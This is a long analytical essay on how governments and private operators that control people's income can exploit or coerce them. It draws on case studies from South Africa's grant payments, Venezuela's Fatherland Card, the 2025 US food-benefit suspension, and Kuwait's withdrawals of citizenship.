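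According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), officials knew by April 2016 that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) would not be ready to take over grant payments from Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), a private company. SASSA's lawyers told it to inform the court. It did so on 28 February 2017, a month before CPS's contract ended, and its only plan was a new contract with CPS.

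CPS argued that only a negotiated contract could settle its terms, which could have let it demand a very high price. The judges held that CPS had taken on a public function and so had a constitutional duty to keep paying grants until someone else could. On 17 March they ordered it to continue for 12 months on the old terms, with independent experts monitoring it. They also barred anyone from using recipients' data for marketing, even with consent. They told the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to explain why she shouldn't personally pay the legal costs, and later made her pay a fifth of them.

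The judges admitted that this order pushed at the limits of their power. A country with weaker courts, or without a constitutional guarantee of social assistance, might have had to pay whatever CPS asked.

A year later SASSA asked the court to let CPS keep paying people who collected cash for six more months. It had advertised for a replacement only in late January 2018. Its lawyer told the court that no contingency plan existed, but SASSA filed one three days later. In *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018), the judges of the Constitutional Court of South Africa inferred that SASSA had wanted to force them into an extension, but they granted it anyway. CPS paid 3.16 million people in cash that April and 221,599 in September, its last month, according to TechCentral's *After years of controversy, gov’t to part ways with Net1* (2018).

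### Selling loans to people on grants

While CPS paid the grants, other Net1 companies sold recipients loans, funeral insurance, phone credit and electricity. They took what they were owed from a recipient's account as soon as her grant arrived. Some women went to paypoints at 4:30 in the morning, in their pyjamas, to try to withdraw their money first.

By 2017 about R550 million a month (roughly $42 million) went from recipients' accounts to financial services, mostly Net1's, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Serge Belamant, Sassa and the ‘war chest’ of poor people* (2017). The contract allowed CPS to use recipients' data only for paying grants. But a business plan for Net1's insurance company described salespeople scanning a customer's card and fingerprint, and treating the fingerprint as permission to read her account information. Call-centre staff at Moneyline, the group's lender, said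 the company dealt only with grant recipients and didn't need their bank statements.

Serge Belamant, Net1's chairman, denied under oath that CPS shared recipients' data and said two regulators had rejected the complaints. Net1's lawyers argued that the accounts were a private matter between recipients and their bank. That defence is weak because the bank was CPS's subcontractor and the contract covered subcontractors too. The evidence is strong that Net1 used the grant system to sell loans, although many recipients agreed to borrow.

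Access to the grants made lending almost risk-free. In 2008, when Net1 paid grants in five provinces, it expected that about 35% of its ordinary small loans might go unpaid, but it set aside nothing for loans to grant recipients. James and colleagues found that other lenders used the payment system similarly, and that families often pledged children's grants, which the law forbids. They interviewed only people in debt, so their study can't show how common this was.

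If a lender took $200 a month from the welder's $1,125, she would have $925 left, $75 less than she needs to live on. She would probably have to borrow again.

SASSA threatened to end the contract in January 2013 and to seek a court order against the deductions in 2014, but did neither. Such threats were hard to make credible when nobody else could pay the grants.

CPS had little reason to stop anyone's grant, because it earned a fee for each recipient and Net1's lender needed customers with a steady income. The case shows that an operator can take a share of people's income, but it therefore provides no evidence on whether an operator would cut off critics.

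### Life after the contract

In April 2026 the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust and Another v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2026) ordered CPS to refund R81.3 million in profit from the invalid contract, about $5 million. But CPS had been in liquidation since 2020. It had R51 million in undisputed assets, and its creditors had already proved claims of R779 million. If all the creditors shared those assets in proportion to their claims, SASSA would receive

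R81.3 million × 51 / (779 + 81.3) ≈ R4.8 million

of the refund, before the costs of liquidation. If the tax authority wins its disputed claim, which ranks ahead of SASSA's, SASSA may get nothing. The liquidator saw no prospect of recovering money from related companies.

The switch also made it harder for some recipients to collect their grants. The Post Office took over in 2018, and SASSA cut the number of paypoints from 10,000 to 1,740. In the rural settlement of Limehill, people who kept a Net1 card could collect their money at the community hall, while others had to travel at least 40 km. In March 2019 almost a million people still used Net1 accounts.

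Public ownership didn't solve the problem either. The Post Office collapsed, and the state-owned Postbank inherited its contract. When SASSA tried to end the contract, Postbank insisted on 18 months' notice, then went to court to keep it and lost (allAfrica, 2025). SASSA gave it three more months anyway (Damons, 2025). In August 2026 Postbank warned recipients that they might have trouble getting their grants if they didn't replace their old cards by the end of the month. A parliamentary committee worried that older and disabled people were struggling to do so (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

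SASSA is in a stronger position now. It pays about 12 million people through 22 banks and other institutions, according to GroundUp's *SASSA assures Parliament grants will be paid when Postbank contract ends*, so recipients who dislike one provider can switch to another.

### ID.me and Login.gov

American agencies have outsourced identity checks more than payments. To join ID.me, a private company, a user photographs a document such as a driver's licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. In July 2026, ID.me counted more than 172 million members and 22 federal agency customers. Members can also use their ID.me wallet to get discounts from over 700 stores, though the company says it never sells their data.

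ID.me is the only company that runs these stricter checks for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. People used the online services that require them more than 150 million times between June 2021 and November 2024, according to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025). The auditors found that the IRS received performance data from ID.me but couldn't show that it had measurable goals of its own.

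ID.me says it raised the share of people who pass the IRS check from 40% under the old system to more than 70%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025). Up to 30% could still fail. Some of them are impostors, and others give up halfway or have a blurred photograph. The IRS has no target, so it can't say whether 70% is good enough, according to Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing*.

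A failed identity check is more serious for someone applying for income. In 2021 more than 20 states used ID.me to check unemployment claims, and people the software couldn't verify had to wait for a video call. A congressional investigation later found that the wait averaged more than four hours in many of those states, although the company had publicly claimed about two. In 2022 public anger over facial recognition led the IRS to offer taxpayers a video interview instead.

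In *Identity Crisis*, Kuttner (2026) objects to the government handing a basic public function to a for-profit monopoly. But the government already has its own sign-in service, Login.gov. A White House budget office memo, Vought's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), makes it the standard way to sign in to federal services, with some exceptions. The memo notes that agencies often pay companies to verify details that the government may already hold.

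Login.gov, the public sign-on service, has had failures too. In 2023 an inspector general found that the agency behind it had misled other agencies by claiming that the service met a federal standard for identity checks when it didn't. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025) found that the agency had yet to show that it was testing its data backups. A universal sign-on makes such weaknesses more serious, because someone locked out of Login.gov could lose online access to many agencies at once.

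At present she would probably still be paid, because Social Security sends pensions to people who have never opened an online account. The agency had 105 million online accounts in September 2026, far short of its goal of 200 million for the year (Robles, 2026, *SSA's lead had set a goal of 200M online accounts this year*). But lawyers increasingly advise clients to open an account, and Vought describes phone, paper and in-person services as more costly and often less secure. If agencies cut those services to save money, failing the online check would matter more.

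### Suspended users and drivers

Social media companies provide the best evidence of how private operators handle large numbers of account decisions, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report on those decisions. When a platform suspends a user's account or stops her payments, it must usually tell her why, which rule she broke and whether software made the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also give her at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not let software alone decide the complaint. She can then go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

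By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. The independent bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These figures cover deleted posts as well as suspended accounts. They aren't error rates for all moderation decisions, because people with good cases are more likely to complain.

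Most people never complain, though. Suppose an operator with 100 million recipients suspends 500,000 of them in a year. If a fifth appeal and 30% of those win, it restores 30,000 accounts. If 10% of the other 400,000 suspensions were also wrong, a third of the rate among those who appealed, the operator would have cut off another 40,000 people by mistake without finding out.

Drivers and couriers are a closer comparison than social media users, because losing a social media account seldom stops anyone from paying rent. *Fired by an App* (2023), by the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, surveyed 810 Californian drivers. Two-thirds said that Uber or Lyft had deactivated their accounts, temporarily or permanently. Among those drivers, 30% said they got no explanation and 12% said they lost their homes. A drivers' group helped run the survey, so aggrieved drivers were probably more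 likely to answer. But courts have found similar problems. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers were effectively automated, because staff played little more than a symbolic part in them.

A driver can often sign up with a competitor or look for other work, but in a society without wages, a person whose income account was suspended might have nowhere else to go. She would need a much faster answer than a social media user does. The EU's independent bodies normally have 90 days to decide a case. By then, the welder would have run out of savings and be $1,000 short. A separate EU directive on platform work gives companies two weeks to answer a worker's request for review, and she could get by for that long.

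The operator's incentives would also differ from those of Uber, which loses fares when it removes a good driver. A company paying a basic income out of its own profits would save $1,125 a month by removing the welder, so it would have less reason to look for mistaken removals. If the state paid it a fee per recipient, as SASSA paid CPS, it would have a reason to keep her enrolled and might even overlook fraud.

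### Company scrip

Some American coal companies controlled both their workers' income and where the workers could spend it. From the late 19th century, they issued scrip, in the form of tokens or paper, which miners could spend at the company store. Scrip was usually an advance on wages, and other shops accepted it at a discount or not at all.

The economic historian Price Fishback found in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Soul to the Company Store"?* (1986) that company stores generally charged prices similar to those of independent stores nearby, and that many miners received much of their pay in cash. His findings challenged folk songs and union speeches that portrayed the company store as a trap that kept miners in permanent debt.

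Fishback's explanation was competition for workers. Even where a town had only one store, miners could move to one of hundreds of other mines, and they moved often. A company that overcharged for flour would have had to pay higher wages to keep them.

Competition between employers protected miners less when the employers wanted the same thing, such as keeping out the union. Many coal companies also owned their workers' houses, and in the West Virginia strikes of the early 1920s they evicted families who supported the union. A miner could escape high prices by changing employer, but a union member gained little by moving if the other mines also refused to hire him.

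AI companies that paid people in computing credits would be issuing something close to scrip. Even if several companies did so, recipients might be less protected than Fishback's miners, whose employers competed because they needed labour. A company that needed no workers would not have that reason to attract recipients, and might prefer to lose an expensive one to a rival. It might still compete for people as customers, or because a law let each person choose which company received public money to serve her. Competition of the second kind would depend on the government continuing to provide the money.

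Even if the state is the only payer, competition could improve the accounts through which people receive their money. South Africa's banks have reason to compete for grant recipients because each new account can bring in deposits and fees. But if SASSA stops a grant, none of the 22 institutions has any reason to replace the money.

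## Using payments to win votes or obedience

Cash Paymaster Services wanted to lend money to South Africa's grant recipients. A governing party that wants recipients' votes has more ways to influence them than a contractor does, because it can change the size of a payment, the rules and the payment date.

A party can gain support from payments without doing anything wrong. Suppose a government starts paying the welder from the earlier examples $1,125 a month, under a rule that covers everyone in her position. She is better off and votes for the party responsible. Political scientists often call this gratitude, though it may just be self-interest. Democracies depend on voters rewarding policies they like. Clientelism is an exchange of benefits for support, as when a party worker gets the welder a food box and expects her to attend the next rally in return. Coercion is a threat to take away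 something she already has unless she votes or behaves as she is told.

Whether an offer is a reward or a threat depends on what the recipient could count on anyway. If a party offers an electrician $50 to attend a rally, she can stay home without losing anything she already had. If party workers decide each month whether a welder with no other income gets her $1,125, they may call it a reward, but she could lose everything she lives on if she stays home. Clientelism therefore turns into coercion more easily when people have no other income.

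Telling voters "My opponent will cut your pension" is ordinary campaigning, whether or not it is true, because the cut would apply to everyone regardless of how they voted. It would be coercion if the speaker controlled the pensions and planned to cut off only people who voted the wrong way.

All of these can produce the same opinion poll, in which recipients like the government more than other people do. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how payments change:

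| | Who gets paid | Around an election | What happens to a known critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Anyone who meets the published rule | Nothing unusual | She is still paid |
| Clientelism | People whose support the party wants to win or keep | Extra or earlier payments where votes are in doubt | She misses out on extras, or gets a better offer |
| Coercion | People who already depend on the money | Threats, and checks on who has voted | Her money stops, or she believes it will |

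### What rule-based programmes do to votes

Uruguay's PANES programme paid poor households a monthly benefit from 2005 to 2007, under a left-wing government that had just taken office. Officials gave each applicant a poverty score and used a fixed cut-off to decide who got the money. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households just on either side of the cut-off, which were nearly identical apart from the payment. Those who received it were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

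The difference persisted after the payments ended, so a threat to stop them is unlikely to explain it, although poor families could still have worried about losing other benefits. Manacorda and colleagues think recipients had learned which party cared about people like them. However, their study measured what people told interviewers, not how they voted.

Researchers disagree about the evidence from Mexico on whether welfare payments win votes. The government introduced Progresa, its school-attendance programme, in randomly chosen villages first. By the 2000 presidential election, some villages had been enrolled for about 21 months and others for about six. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) found that early enrolment raised turnout by about 7% and the governing party's vote share by about 9%. Opposition parties didn't lose votes, so the programme seemed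 to have brought more government supporters to the polls without converting anyone. Threats couldn't easily explain the difference, since by election day both groups of villages had a payment to lose.

Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* They reanalysed Progresa with corrected data and different statistical methods, and found no effect on votes for the government. They also found none in a large randomised trial of Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance programme. Their result probably deserves more weight for Mexico, because it corrects the earlier data and holds in a second programme. It doesn't directly contradict the Uruguayan result, because the two countries' programmes differed politically. A new government had made PANES its flagship policy, whereas all the main parties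 supported Seguro Popular, so voters had less reason to credit any one of them.

If voters don't reward politicians for payments that follow a fixed rule, politicians who want votes in return have a reason to keep some control over who gets paid. A universal payment would make it harder to trade money for individual votes. But a government could still raise the amount just before an election, and an unelected ruler could use a general handout to discourage unrest, as Gulf monarchies have done.

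### Venezuela's Fatherland Card

Venezuela is the best-documented case of a government linking welfare records to voting. President Nicolás Maduro's government introduced the *Carnet de la Patria*, or Fatherland Card, during an economic collapse that brought hyperinflation and food shortages. In 2017 it hired the Chinese company ZTE to build a database and a mobile payment system for the card as part of a $70 million project, according to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*. Cantv, the state telecoms company, ran the database.

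A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2018) drew on employees and screenshots to show that the database recorded people's families, jobs, incomes, property, medical histories, benefits and social media use. It also recorded whether they belonged to a political party and whether they had voted. Applicants had to say whether they had all their teeth, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Responses to Information Requests*. Dental information could help a ministry plan care, but a food programme has no obvious use for party membership.

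The card's payment platform is the Patria System. Its web address is registered to the ruling party rather than a state agency, according to DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026), a study of Venezuelan surveillance. Users must keep updating their details and answering surveys to stay eligible. They report relatives and other contacts, so administrators can map the connections of people who never signed up.

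The card mattered most for getting food. Since 2016, local committees (CLAPs) have sold subsidised food boxes to households. Penfold (2018), in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*, estimates that nearly 70% of the population relied on the boxes in some form and treats the card as essential for getting one. The economist Francisco Rodríguez (2024), in *How Clientelism Works*, says that the programme encouraged families to register but didn't require it. Local practice may well have varied, and a family told that it needed the card could not easily check.

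During the regional elections of October 2017, people could renew their cards at "Red Points" that the government set up beside polling stations. Some voters said they had to leave their card at the Red Point, vote, and then come back for it. Penfold reports that by late afternoon the operators could see who hadn't renewed, and contacted those people to urge them to come. He acknowledges that nobody can confirm how widespread the stricter practices were.

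The ruling party won 18 of 23 states with 54% of the vote, although polls had pointed to an opposition victory. Penfold estimates that 656,000 votes had moved from the opposition to the government since 2015, and thinks the card could explain much of this. His main evidence is a telephone survey of 1,200 people that month, which found that 63% of the population held the card. Among people who identified with the government's movement, 95% both held the card and had voted for the government, compared with 31% of opposition supporters.

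Electoral experts working for the opposition ran the survey, and the opposition had an interest in blaming its defeat on something other than its own campaign. Penfold also describes the 31% inconsistently, in one place as a share of all opposition supporters and in another as a share of only those who used the card, which would be a much smaller group.

Even if every figure is right, the survey shows only a correlation. Government supporters were presumably more eager to get a government card. Opposition supporters who voted for the government may have feared losing their food, but they may also have been frustrated by their own side's divisions. Penfold doesn't rule out ballot stuffing either.

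Another of his figures suggests a smaller effect on turnout. Among people registered for food boxes, 63% said they had voted, compared with an official national turnout of 61%. The gap would probably be wider if the Red Points had driven large numbers of recipients to the polls. But recipients were poorer than average and might have voted less without the card.

Before the May 2018 presidential election, Maduro told a rally that he was thinking of giving a prize to people who came out to vote with the card. "You give, I give," he said. He later backed away from this promise, which would have broken Venezuelan law on vote-buying, according to Rodríguez. But Red Points again appeared near the polling booths, and people could scan their cards there to register for a "fatherland prize". After the vote, a state bank and other government offices sent Cantv lists of their employees to find out who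 had voted, according to Packt Hub's summary of what a manager who had worked on the servers told Reuters.

### Why a belief in monitoring is enough

The government could use the Red Points to record that a person had turned up, but not how they voted. A threat can still work if voters think their ballots might not be secret.

The welder can work out what a vote against the government might cost her. Let b be the chance, in her own estimate, that officials will find out how she voted and stop her income. The expected cost is then b × D × T, the earlier formula for the cost of protesting with b in place of p. If she puts b at only 2% and expects to lose six months' money, it comes to

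0.02 × 6 × $1,125 = $135

A welfare recipient's vote is very unlikely to decide an election. If a change of government were worth $50,000 to her, and she had a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote, her expected gain would be five cents. People also vote out of duty or conviction, and many would accept the risk of losing their payments. But the threat of losing them can sway her even if she sees only a small chance that officials will find out how she voted, and the true chance could be zero.

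Such a threat also takes little effort for the government, because officials never have to carry it out if everyone obeys. India's proposal to ask benefit recipients for their voter card numbers could raise similar fears even if no official ever checked who had voted.

Venezuelans had reason to believe that the government kept lists. In 2004 it circulated the names of several million people who had signed petitions to remove Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez. Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the names to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points after the list came out. This is stronger evidence of punishment than any published about the card. It also shows that wages didn't fully protect government critics, presumably because many Venezuelans worked for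 the state or for firms that needed its goodwill.

Neighbours could watch recipients without any database. Most members of each food committee came from pro-government organisations, and the person who handed out boxes on a street usually served no more than 15 families, so she would know who had gone to which rally. One recipient in Caracas said a group of residents stopped getting boxes after opposition legislators visited the community. Rodríguez quotes a committee member who said that when food ran short, "I am not going to stop giving food to a revolutionary" to feed someone who would criticise the government. Officials have denied discrimination, and the programme's former head called the accusation "a complete lie".

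### The repeated election in Barinas

These accounts suggest that the government rewarded loyal supporters. Rodríguez tested this using an election that nobody had expected.

In November 2021 an opposition candidate was ahead in the count for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state. On 30 November the Supreme Court halted the count and ordered a new election for 9 January 2022, because another government body had barred the candidate from office without telling the electoral authorities in time. The ruling party had less than six weeks to win over voters in one state.

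Rodríguez compared Barinas with neighbouring Apure, a similar state where the November race had also been close but nobody had to vote again. In March 2022 interviewers asked about 2,500 household heads in the two states how many food boxes they had received in each recent month, and how they had voted. He checked whether deliveries changed more in Barinas than in Apure during the extra campaign. This avoids the main weakness of Penfold's survey, which is that loyal supporters may always be keener to sign up for boxes. That wouldn't explain why deliveries changed in one state between the two elections.

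The campaign multiplied a Barinas household's odds of getting at least one box by 3.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 80%. The number of boxes per household rose by roughly 28%, though that estimate is only borderline statistically significant. People in Barinas were also much more likely to say their December box had come early.

The raw figures are less clear. The share of families getting a box rose in both states before the repeat vote, but it rose less in Barinas. After the election, it fell much faster there. The estimate depends partly on that later fall, which looks like the end of a campaign but is less convincing than a sharp rise before the vote would have been.

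People who had voted for third-party candidates in November received about 26% more boxes than ruling-party voters, after allowing for the pattern in Apure, so the extra boxes didn't go mainly to loyalists. Voters for the main opposition coalition saw about the same change as ruling-party voters. When Rodríguez grouped people by how they described their own politics, opposition supporters who disliked the main opposition coalition again had the highest estimate, but the difference from government supporters was small and only weakly significant.

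A party that wanted to win and knew roughly who was undecided would behave this way, so the pattern fits clientelism better than punishment. But the study measures changes during one campaign, so it could miss a constant bias, such as a committee always giving opposition families fewer boxes. The results also rely on people remembering deliveries several months later and being willing to tell a stranger how they had voted.

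The food boxes don't seem to have bought many votes. People whose deliveries increased were somewhat more likely to switch their vote to the government, but the link wasn't statistically significant once Rodríguez compared people within the same municipality. The opposition won the repeat election by 14 points. The subsidised food made up only about 7% of what an average household ate, so most people could take the box and still vote as they liked without risking much. Someone who depended on the government for everything would risk more by voting against it.

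### The Patria System after Maduro

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. DFRLab reported in March that the surveillance system, including the state's apps, remained fully operational. The EU's asylum agency (EUAA) says in *Aftermath of US intervention* that Rodríguez has distanced herself from Maduro's way of governing, but that the structure of his authoritarian government is still in place.

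The government has kept using the platform to pay people. In June it opened a special register on it for families hit by two earthquakes, according to state radio (Lugo (2026), in *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026*). On 4 December it began paying the month's family benefit, worth about $15, to heads of household (Reina (2026), in *Comienza la entrega del Bono Único Familiar por el Sistema Patria*). Recipients must be registered in the system (Aray (2026), in *Sistema Patria activa pago del Bono Único Familiar diciembre*).

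In July the EUAA still described the card as necessary for food boxes. It cites a national survey in which 82% of all households, and 63% of households that weren't poor, received the boxes in 2025. With coverage that wide, the committees can't have refused every opposition family, though they could have singled out a few people.

The current payments may be impartial. It is unclear whether officials still check who has voted, or whether they have deleted the old political records. A new government that wants to help earthquake victims quickly has good reason to keep a working register, but a later government could find the political data still in it.

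### America's food benefits in the 2025 shutdown

About 42 million people in the United States were receiving SNAP, the federal grocery benefit, when a dispute over payments arose in November 2025. For the first time in the program's history, the government failed to send out a month's benefits on schedule. The dispute didn't require anyone to know a recipient's politics.

Much of the federal government had shut down on 1 October because Congress hadn't passed a budget. Republicans had a Senate majority but needed some Democratic votes to pass one. Democrats refused to provide them unless Republicans extended health insurance subsidies that were about to expire.

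October's food benefits went out as usual. Late that month the Department of Agriculture announced there would be none on 1 November. It had a contingency fund of about $5 billion, less than the $8 billion or more that a month of benefits cost. In an earlier version of its shutdown plan, the department had said it could spend the fund on regular benefits during a shutdown, but it now said the law didn't allow this.

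Republicans blamed the Democrats, who had voted more than a dozen times against a bill that would have reopened the government and paid for SNAP. Democrats replied that the administration had money available and was choosing to let people go hungry to pressure their party. Both accounts are partly right. Without a budget the programme would eventually have run out of money, but the administration stopped payments before it had spent the money available.

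Cities and charities sued in Rhode Island, and about half the states sued in Massachusetts. On 31 October, Judge John McConnell in Rhode Island ordered the administration to use the contingency fund, and Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts found that the suspension was probably unlawful. The administration then agreed to pay part of the benefits. On 4 November, President Trump wrote that people would get their benefits only when the Democrats reopened the government, although the White House said it was still complying with the court.

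On 6 November McConnell ordered full payment by the next day, using other money the department had set aside for children's meals. Several states sent out full benefits at once. On the evening of 7 November the Supreme Court temporarily paused the order, and the department told states to undo any full payments. So for several days a family's food budget depended on how quickly its state had acted. Full payments resumed across the country only after Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November.

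This general cut used recipients' hardship to pressure politicians in the other party. Nobody asked recipients to vote or behave differently, so a family could do nothing to get its own payment back.

The courts acted much faster than in the Australian and Dutch scandals, issuing their first orders a day before the money was due. But appeals held up full payment until the politicians had settled. If the welder's whole income had stopped for those 12 days, she would have spent about $400 of her $2,000 savings on basic needs, and many families on food benefits have no savings.

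Recipients' votes should be a strong defence against a cut that affects everyone. They are a weaker defence when two parties can blame each other, because voters must first work out who is responsible. The pressure from missing food benefits may also have worked. Eight senators from the Democratic side eventually voted to reopen the government without winning the subsidies, and some of them cited the harm the shutdown was doing. Unpaid federal workers and cancelled flights also put pressure on them, so it is hard to say how much the missing benefits contributed. If wages had disappeared, a similar budget dispute could stop almost every household's income, and the party that cared more about avoiding that would face more pressure to give in.

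## Governments that live on resource income rather than taxes

When the American government delayed food benefits in 2025, it was still funded mainly by taxes on people's work. If machines did nearly all the work, a government would have to be funded from the profits they generated. The nearest existing comparison is a rent-funded state, which gets most of its income from resources or assets rather than from taxes on its people's work. Oil states are the large examples, and the Marshall Islands' trust fund provides this kind of income on a tiny scale.

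According to *Visit to Kuwait* (Alsalem, 2026), a report to the UN Human Rights Council, oil brings in about nine-tenths of Kuwait's government revenue, the country has no personal income tax, and foreigners hold 78% of all jobs. The government passes some of the oil money on to citizens through payments and privileges. Noria Research calls these "citizenship rents" and describes income in Kuwait as partly separated from work.

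### Why oil might weaken citizens

In a 1970 paper on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described "rentier states". Since taxpayers can withhold their money, rulers who need it have often given them a say in government. A ruler with oil income doesn't need to make that bargain. He can spend the money on benefits to keep people content and on police to control those who are not.

Suppose a share t of a government's revenue comes from taxes on people's work, and protesters withhold a fraction k of those taxes. The government loses t × k of its revenue. If t is 80% and k is 25%, it loses 20%, which is a crisis. If t is 5% and k is still 25%, it loses 1.25%.

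In *Position*, a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) expect something similar from governments that live on AI taxes. They also write that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That may be fair for Venezuela in its worst years, but most Saudi and Omani citizens live far better. Rulers who don't depend on taxes can be generous, but the theory predicts that people have little say in whether the generosity continues.

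### What the statistics can show

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East.

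This method relies heavily on comparing countries, which differ in many ways that no dataset records. If a kingdom with oil is a dictatorship and a republic without oil is a democracy, the cause could be the oil or a history that began centuries before anyone drilled. Measuring oil as a share of the economy can also mislead, because a bad government that ruins its country's factories and farms will make the country look more dependent on oil, even if it pumps no more than before.

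Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They mostly compared each country with itself over time, using data on political systems from as early as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic after it starts relying on oil. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

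Comparing a country with itself over time controls for anything about it that never changes, such as its geography. But the comparison can miss oil's effect if oil prevents a country from changing. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it had oil and still is one, so its record shows no decline in democracy, but without oil it might have become a democracy. Haber and Menaldo knew about this problem and also compared oil countries with neighbours that lacked oil, but that brings back some of the difficulties of comparing different countries.

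Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argue that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and received the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after that change, an effect that averaging over two centuries had hidden.

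This explanation is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches rulers, and before the 1970s much oil income didn't reach them. But much else changed in those decades, including a wave of democracy in countries without oil and the end of the Cold War. Researchers who already know the history can also choose a cutoff date that shows an effect. The evidence seems good enough to say that oil has helped existing autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but it is much weaker for the claim that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

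### Kuwait's withdrawn citizens

Kuwait shows what can happen to people when their income depends on legal status. About 1.5 million of its nearly five million residents are citizens. Citizens receive healthcare, education, access to government jobs, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National (2025). Most employed Kuwaitis work for the state, so it provides both their wages and their benefits.

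Kuwait also had the only elected parliament in the Gulf monarchies with real power to check the ruling family. Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023 and dissolved it in February 2024. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in April. On 10 May he dissolved that one too and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, blaming political deadlock and corruption (ABC News, *Kuwait's emir dissolves parliament again, amid political gridlock in oil-rich nation*). According to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024), this gave the emir and his government the power to make laws and left no clear way to bring an assembly back.

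Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship began in March 2024 with 11 people, including the founder of an Islamist party who was living in Turkey. By 15 April 2026 an independent tracker had counted 71,059 in the official gazette, or 4.6% of all citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. The tracker counts only people named in the decrees. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total might be 250,000 to 300,000, or between one in six and one in five Kuwaitis, if it included relatives whose citizenship depended on theirs. No published count supports that estimate, and the government has stopped giving regular totals.

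The campaign continued in October 2026, when Kuwait's government withdrew citizenship from 415 more people, including a billionaire, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Another 33 people lost their citizenship in early December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

Some people lost access to money before they knew why. A grandmother originally from Jordan told AFP, in The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*, that her card failed when she tried to pay for an exercise class. Her bank had temporarily frozen her account because she was no longer Kuwaiti. A retired civil servant lost her pension for more than six months, and her bank loan was frozen too. New Lines Magazine reported on a mother who lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives and feared she could no longer pay her rent. One of her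 children has special needs.

Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* reports that women have lost access to state jobs, schools and healthcare. But Kuwait's delegation told a UN committee in August 2026 that people who lost their citizenship, and their families, could still work in public and private jobs and receive pensions and education (UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait’s Recent Reforms* (2026)).

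Both accounts probably describe part of what happened. Alsalem visited Kuwait at the government's invitation and found that the government had introduced measures to reduce the harm but applied them only sporadically. Women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage had three months to show that they had seriously tried to recover their old nationality. Middle East Eye reports that one former Saudi citizen tried, but Saudi Arabia refused to take her back.

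The government also set a political condition. The interior minister, Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah, said on television that women naturalised by marriage would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". Most of the women who had agreed to speak to New Lines Magazine then withdrew or asked it to delete their testimony, and the magazine thinks his remark helps explain why. The rights group Salam documented the case of a woman who said in an online discussion that she would recover her citizenship through the law. She lost her phone line and public healthcare, and the authorities eventually deported her to Egypt without her children. This is one case from a campaigning organisation, but a few such cases could discourage many people from speaking out.

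### The government's reasons and the 2026 law

The government says it is removing people who forged documents or illegally held a second nationality, and some of them surely did. A source told New Lines Magazine that a stateless shepherd gave three sheep to a member of the naturalisation committee, who put the shepherd's photograph on the file of an applicant nobody could find and made the shepherd a citizen under the applicant's name.

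Fraud can't explain most of the campaign, though. In the two months to 8 February 2025, 31,703 women lost citizenship they had lawfully gained by marrying Kuwaitis. They make up 45% of the withdrawals counted by April 2026. The government abolished naturalisation by marriage and applied the change to marriages back to 1987. It also took citizenship from singers, actors and footballers whom earlier governments had naturalised for services to the country. In April 2026 it did the same to 2,176 adult children of Kuwaiti mothers. Most of these adult children had lived in Kuwait all their lives.

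Sergie (2026) reports in *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* that the minister also argued a new law would prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship. This is hard to reconcile with what the delegation told the UN, because taking away people's citizenship saves little money if they keep their pensions, schooling and state jobs.

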